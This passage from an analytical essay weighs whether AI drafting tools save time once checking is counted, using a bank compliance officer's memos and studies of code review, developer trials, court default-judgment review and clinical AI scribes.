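This condition does not depend on the share $q$. If the outputs all look alike to her, the best policy is therefore to check all of them or none of them. Checking a sample is still useful for estimating the error rate. She can also focus her checks on outputs where an error is more likely or would do more harm.

For memos with a 910-hour penalty, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.47% of the model's drafts are wrong. She would need about 640 error-free memos in a row to show that the error rate was that low, by the same arithmetic as for Utah's acne prescriptions. Checking them at four hours each would take her 2,560 hours.

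Routine letters are much easier to test. Suppose sorting a letter by hand takes six minutes, checking the model's choice takes three, and a letter sent to the wrong department wastes an hour. If the model's error rate is below about 6%, checking takes more time than it saves. About 50 letters without a mistake would be enough to show that the rate is that low, and she could check them in two and a half hours.

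Checking a small sample gives little protection against rare, severe errors. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 independent outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. If her check catches only 80% of errors, the rate could be as high as about 1.25%. If she finds one error in the 300, it could be as high as about 1.6%, even if her check is perfect.

Now suppose one output in 1,000 contains an error that does as much harm as losing 20,000 hours of work, such as an instruction to delete records that the bank has to keep. A sample of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no such error, in which case the tool will look flawless. But the expected harm is 20 hours per output, twice the time the officer would need to do the task by hand. The bank can protect itself better by keeping the tool away from tasks where an error could do that much harm, or by requiring a second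 approval before any deletion.

A measured track record with the same tool on the same task can justify lighter checking, as Opinion 512 allows for some work outside court. *From Process to Evidence* argues that private pilots seldom provide one. A lawyer tries the tool on a few documents, finds the results acceptable and relies on it afterwards, without recording or sharing what she found. If reviewers accept most drafts unchanged, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. Even if the tool stays the same, its answers can become wrong when a legislature amends a statute. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

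The bank can use a tested error rate to estimate how many errors 500 similar memos will contain, which is what the net-gain formula requires, even though the rate can't show that any one memo is right. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each is a particular piece of writing. Its own proposal to publish failure rates by task would make little sense if that were true.

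### When someone else pays for the mistake

So far $H$ has covered all the harm from a missed error, but the person who decides whether to check may bear only part of it. With the officer's original figures, her expected loss is $0.5 + 0.1H$ hours if she signs the memo unread and $5.45 + 0.005H$ hours if she uses the four-hour check. If these are her options, she loses less by signing unread whenever her share of the harm from an error is below about 52 hours. The same error might lose the bank 500 hours. The bank's expected loss is then 50.5 hours for an unread memo and 7.95 for a checked one.

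A better model can make the bank worse off. Suppose the officer would lose 60 hours to an error, so she checks when the model is right 90% of the time. At 95%, she can expect to lose 3.5 hours by signing unread and about 5.1 by checking, so she stops checking. The bank's expected loss per memo rises from 7.95 hours to 25.5, even though the model makes half as many errors. Huang and colleagues also find that a more capable AI can reduce a worker's value to her employer. The worker in their result acts rationally in her own interest, so it doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust. They find that employers can make this less likely by rewarding verification where they can observe it.

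Catalini and colleagues extend this kind of argument to the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task:

- The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. A firm automates a task when this cost is below the wage it would pay a person.
- The cost to verify depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. A firm verifies the result when this cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety.

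As automation gets cheaper, more tasks fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where producing output is cheap but checking it costs more than the firm will pay. Firms use the output anyway, because they keep the savings while customers and the public bear much of the harm. A firm that bears only a tenth of a 500-hour loss is in a position like the officer's, because its 50-hour share is just below the point at which her check would save more time than it takes. Competitors that skip the check have lower costs, making it harder for a careful firm to continue.

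The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The most questionable one for compliance work is the formula for the cost to verify,

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t_{fb}}{S},$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $S$ is her experience and $t_{fb}$ is the time until the truth about an outcome emerges. This suits a venture capital investment, whose quality may be unclear for years. It suits a retention rule badly. An examiner may take years to discover that the bank deleted a file too soon, but the officer can read the rule this afternoon.

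Catalini and colleagues also assume that automation reduces the routine work from which people gain experience. In the simplest version of their model, halving that practice without replacing it eventually halves experience and doubles the cost to verify. This is a problem for Slaw's comparison with junior lawyers, because a firm that replaces its juniors may later have fewer partners who can check anything. Simulated practice could fill the gap, but the paper doesn't estimate its size. The paper also assumes that AI checkers are much less effective when they share blind spots with the models they check, but doesn't measure the effect. Its analysis of why firms deploy too much is only a sketch, and Catalini and colleagues promise a full formal treatment in a later version.

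Compliance work should be a partial exception, by the paper's account. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring expert verifiers where liability is high, such as in healthcare, financial services and defence. A bank that faces fines for false reports bears more of the harm they cause, so it has a reason to pay for checks. The researchers still expect even these firms to move from checking everything to checking samples as output grows.

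Making people bear the harm of bad advice is not always enough to make them check it. The Reddit users whom Owens and colleagues studied stood to lose their own cases, but without legal training they would have found the advice very hard to check.

Some pressure to use the tools comes from within the legal system. A lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) argues that lawyers and judges have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace" AI to make their work cheaper and quicker. *From Process to Evidence* reports that a New York State Bar Association task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use it. If clients come to expect the lower price, comparing the model with ten hours of manual work may no longer be enough to decide whether to use it. An officer with three hours for the memo doesn't have time to write it by hand or to spend four hours checking the model's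 draft. After half an hour with the model, she has two and a half hours left, and on the detection curve above, a check of that length would miss about 15% of the errors.

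## What workplace studies show about net gains

The hours in the officer's examples are assumptions. To measure how much time people actually save, researchers have to time the whole job, including the checking, and test whether the finished work is correct. Few studies do both, and most of the large ones come from software, where employers can usually set their own standards for reviewing the output.

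### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software, so its work is not regulated in the way that a bank's record-keeping is.

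Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of that increase would have happened anyway. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. A bank with decades-old systems should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

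Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table, calculated from the published shares, shows what happened to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| Type of review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
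| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

About nine times as many changes as before went through without human review. AI reviewers took on much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

Judging by the totals, the number of active developers also grew about 1.5-fold, about as much as the number of reviewers. If each reviewer had handled only as many pull requests as before, and each change had been as likely to get a human review, output per developer could hardly have risen. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that developers did not use the time they saved to read each other's code more closely.

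He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. This merge rate is poor evidence about code quality either way, because it can hold steady while the code gets worse if people and bots approve changes more readily.

Reverts are better evidence. A revert undoes a change after the merge, usually because something went wrong. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but pull requests rose faster, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of them. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people who read less code notice fewer faults. If nobody noticed the error,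 the program that deletes records after five years instead of seven would count as a successful merge.

The study also doesn't show how much time verification takes. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, but that is elapsed time, and a change can wait two days for ten minutes of reading. Spending on the coding assistant Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

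Other projects have moved the opposite way. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at public code projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Some of that review is weak, since in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it. Human oversight appears stronger or weaker than for ordinary code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Still, lighter checking seems to be a choice that organisations make, and one that some have reversed.

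### From code written to software released

If people at later stages of the work can't keep up, a large increase in drafts should produce a much smaller increase in finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this on more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later activity. With all three generations of tools in use, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (packaged versions that users install).

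The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

To explain the shrinking gains, they use a production function in which AI output $X$ and human effort $H$ combine to make the finished product $Y$. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the function is

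$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If all quantities start at 1 and human effort stays there, raising $X$ to 2.8, the measured increase in commits, raises $Y$ to 1.24. Raising $X$ without limit raises $Y$ only to 1.26. Past a certain point, faster drafting adds almost nothing unless the human stage speeds up too. Checking time similarly limits the compliance officer's savings.

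Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the way the gains shrink, without having timed anyone reviewing code. A shortage of good ideas for new software could produce some of the same pattern. Their data also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which would include a bank's deletion program.

### Trials that timed whole tasks

Counts of pull requests and releases don't measure how long people worked. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, measured this in a trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded the total time each task took, which included checking and correcting the AI's output.

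The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time. Their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

The tools in that trial are now well out of date, and the follow-up's estimates went in the opposite direction. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 developers work on more than 800 tasks under the same rules. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten who had taken part before (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

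METR considers this data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. A bank that tested a tool on volunteers would have the same problem.

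An earlier set of experiments counted completed tasks instead of hours. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials at three companies that gave a code-completion tool to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, but that figure does not account for any time colleagues spent reviewing the extra work.

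### What workers report

Surveys can cover far more people than a trial, but they rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of what they produced, the median estimates were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week and report a huge increase in speed, even though the project hardly needed a dashboard.

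There are good reasons to discount even the lower numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's staff, who know about the 40-point error in the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

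In the survey of public-sector workers cited earlier, around 80% of AI users felt more productive. They may be right, but developers also felt more productive when timing showed that AI had slowed them down.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied the reviewers' side in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and, in July and August 2026, surveyed a random sample of its reviewers. They collected 2,590 usable responses, and the response rate was 9%. The table compares the situation before and after colleagues began writing code with AI; the rest of the answers were neutral. Some questions went to only a few hundred people.

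| Reviewers' experience | Worse or more often | Better or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the number and pace of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors unable to explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Pull requests with too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |

The comparison with junior lawyers is especially weak when developers can't explain their own code, because a partner can check a junior's work lightly only if the junior understands it. One developer told the researchers that he used to check code more or less closely depending on which colleague had written it, but that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

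Of the respondents who used AI for reviewing, 78% thought it made their reviews better and 68% thought it made them faster. Yet they were slightly more likely than non-users to report difficulty keeping up, possibly because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. These answers are about burden and can't be converted into hours lost.

A smaller survey comes from a setting with stricter rules on data. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 109 engineers, mostly in Germany, in 2025. Interviewees consistently described a shift from writing code to reviewing and debugging AI-written code. In the survey, 70% used AI at least a few times a week to complete code or write short pieces of it, but only 25% used it that often for testing.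 If this is typical, the tools sped up drafting much more than checking. The sample consisted of industry contacts and LinkedIn users, so the percentages are rough.

### Court files, where the gain survived checking

The strongest evidence of a net gain in legal work comes from the narrow task of checking requests for default judgment. A court can give the plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit. In Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff usually have to find the defects in the creditor's papers themselves. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

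Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, for example because the creditor had sued too late. In 10%, another defect should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. These error rates are relevant when assessing an imperfect AI tool, because the alternative may be review by a rushed person.

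The researchers then built an assistant for the task:

1. It finds the pages of the case file that bear on a requirement, such as the date of the last payment.
2. A language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the relevant quotes and tables.
3. Ordinary software looks for each quote in the original file and discards any that it can't find.
4. The model uses the remaining evidence to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a link to the highlighted passage.

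The third step removes invented quotations before anyone sees them. The user still has to decide whether a real passage supports the recommendation.

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each. Random assignment determined which students got the assistant. The recorded time covered the entire review, including any time spent opening the cited pages and disagreeing with the tool. Students without the assistant needed about 49 seconds per requirement and got 88% right. Those with it needed about 37 seconds and got 94% right. The assistant therefore improved both parts of the net-gain formula by saving time and leaving fewer errors at the end.

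The time the tool saved depended on the kind of check. Reviewers saved 34% of their time when checking the date of the last payment and 30% when checking the balance of the debt, both of which otherwise required searching many pages. They saved 18% when checking the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, but that saving might be due to chance. A tool therefore helps most when reviewers spend most of their time finding the evidence rather than judging it.

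An earlier trial supports this explanation. Worledge and colleagues report that Nielsen's group gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Careful readers of a summary still have to find the passage it came from, whereas a highlight takes them to the source.

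The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided without it. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and the students' checking raised that by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. If a case has seven requirements and mistakes are independent, just over a third of assisted reviews would contain at least one wrong decision, compared with nearly three-fifths of unassisted ones.

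A court might not save any time with this tool. At 37 seconds per requirement, an assisted review takes about 4.3 minutes, slightly longer than the court's staff now spend, although the students were new to the work and experienced staff would be faster. If the tool saves no time, its benefit would be greater accuracy. The participants also did not have to answer to a judge for their decisions, and the comparison does not include the work of building the assistant, which needed lawyers, judges and a set of hand-labelled cases.

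Other legal evidence is weaker. In a trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, which Worledge's group also summarise, GPT-4 saved 59 law students a lot of time on drafting assignments but changed the quality little or not at all. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) reports that 90% of legal aid professionals in a 2024 field study felt more productive after a month with AI tools. That figure is self-reported, and the developers in METR's study misjudged their own productivity.

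### Clinical notes

AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. They are a good test of the fourth premise because doctors sign their notes and are responsible for them. Several trials have also studied these tools.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, one group had a scribe called Nabla, another had Microsoft's DAX, and a third worked as usual. The records system logged how long doctors spent in each note, which would include time spent correcting the draft in the note. Nabla cut that time by 9.5% compared with working as usual, while DAX made no significant difference.

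Nabla saved an average of 23 seconds per note, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the other notes took as long as before, each note that Nabla drafted saved about 78 seconds. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study of about 10,000 emergency visits, scribes cut documentation time during the shift by a similar 73 seconds per patient, or 28%. Doctors in both studies could choose when to use the scribe, so they may have picked the visits that suited it.

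Saving 23 seconds per note adds up to 6.4 hours over 1,000 notes. If the scribe leads to one extra missed error in those notes, and fixing it takes more than 6.4 hours, there is no net time saving. The Los Angeles trial doesn't settle whether this happens. Doctors in the trial rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and their average answer was close to "occasionally". The trial also reported one mild adverse event. There were signs of less burnout too, a benefit that a count of hours leaves out.

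A study's result can depend on what it counts as documentation. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, scribes cut the share of the visit spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%. But when the researchers included the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the drafts, the whole visit was not significantly shorter. The fourth premise depends on this second result.

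Some trials did find lasting savings. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a randomised trial in which AI scribes saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day without making the notes worse. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* appears to describe the same trial, in which 66 clinicians started using the tool in three randomly chosen waves.

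*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a much larger comparison, without random assignment, of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than expected without them, and their total time in the records system fell by 13.4 minutes. These savings are worthwhile, but at about 3% of a working day they are far too small to support the claim that a scribe does the doctor's paperwork.

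### What a bank can take from this

Very few trials in regulated work have measured time, checking and accuracy together. Worledge and colleagues believe their trial may be the first on a legal task to find a meaningful improvement in both speed and accuracy. The table shows their result alongside the other main results.

| Work measured | Result with AI | Checking included in the time? | Regulated? |
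|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at one company | 1.46-fold output | No, only delays | No |
| Releases on GitHub | 30% more | No | No |
| Open-source tasks, early 2025 | 19% more time | The developer's own | No |
| Open-source tasks, from August 2025 | 4% to 18% less time, neither significant | The developer's own | No |
| Default judgments | 26% less time, fewer errors | Yes | Yes, but in a simulation |
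| Outpatient notes | 9.5% less time, or no clear change | Yes, if done in the note | Yes |

Financial compliance has to rely on evidence from these fields to estimate net gains. The money-laundering study described earlier had no human analysts for comparison, so a bank can't use it to calculate hours saved.

The default-judgment trial is the closest match for part of the officer's work. To verify her memo about deleting records, she has to check page 14 of the guidance for when the retention period starts. A tool that took her straight to the sentence could well save her a quarter of the time on that step. It would help much less with whether the authorities are investigating the customer, because the guidance does not contain the answer. The trial also had requirements fixed in advance and evidence confined to a file of about 55 pages, while her bankruptcy memo has neither limit.

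The software studies are more useful for predicting where work will pile up than how much a bank will save. When drafting speeds up but the number of reviewers stays the same, either drafts wait or people read them less closely. The company that He's group studied was free to read less closely, but a law firm filing a brief isn't, so its output can grow only as fast as its lawyers can check citations. Where the rules tie the amount of review to risk, a bank can review lower-risk work less closely, though this creates a temptation to cut review too far.

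A bank could answer part of the question itself. Officers would list their memos in advance, and the bank would randomly choose which ones they could draft with AI. Officers would record all their hours on each memo, including checking, and a colleague who didn't know how each memo was written would look for errors. To avoid METR's problem, the bank would have to stop officers from withholding the memos they least wanted to write by hand. Fifty memos in each group would probably be enough to detect a saving of four or five hours, but far too few to measure rare errors. If one checked memo in 200 still contained a serious mistake, there would be a 78% chance that none of the fifty AI-drafted memos did.
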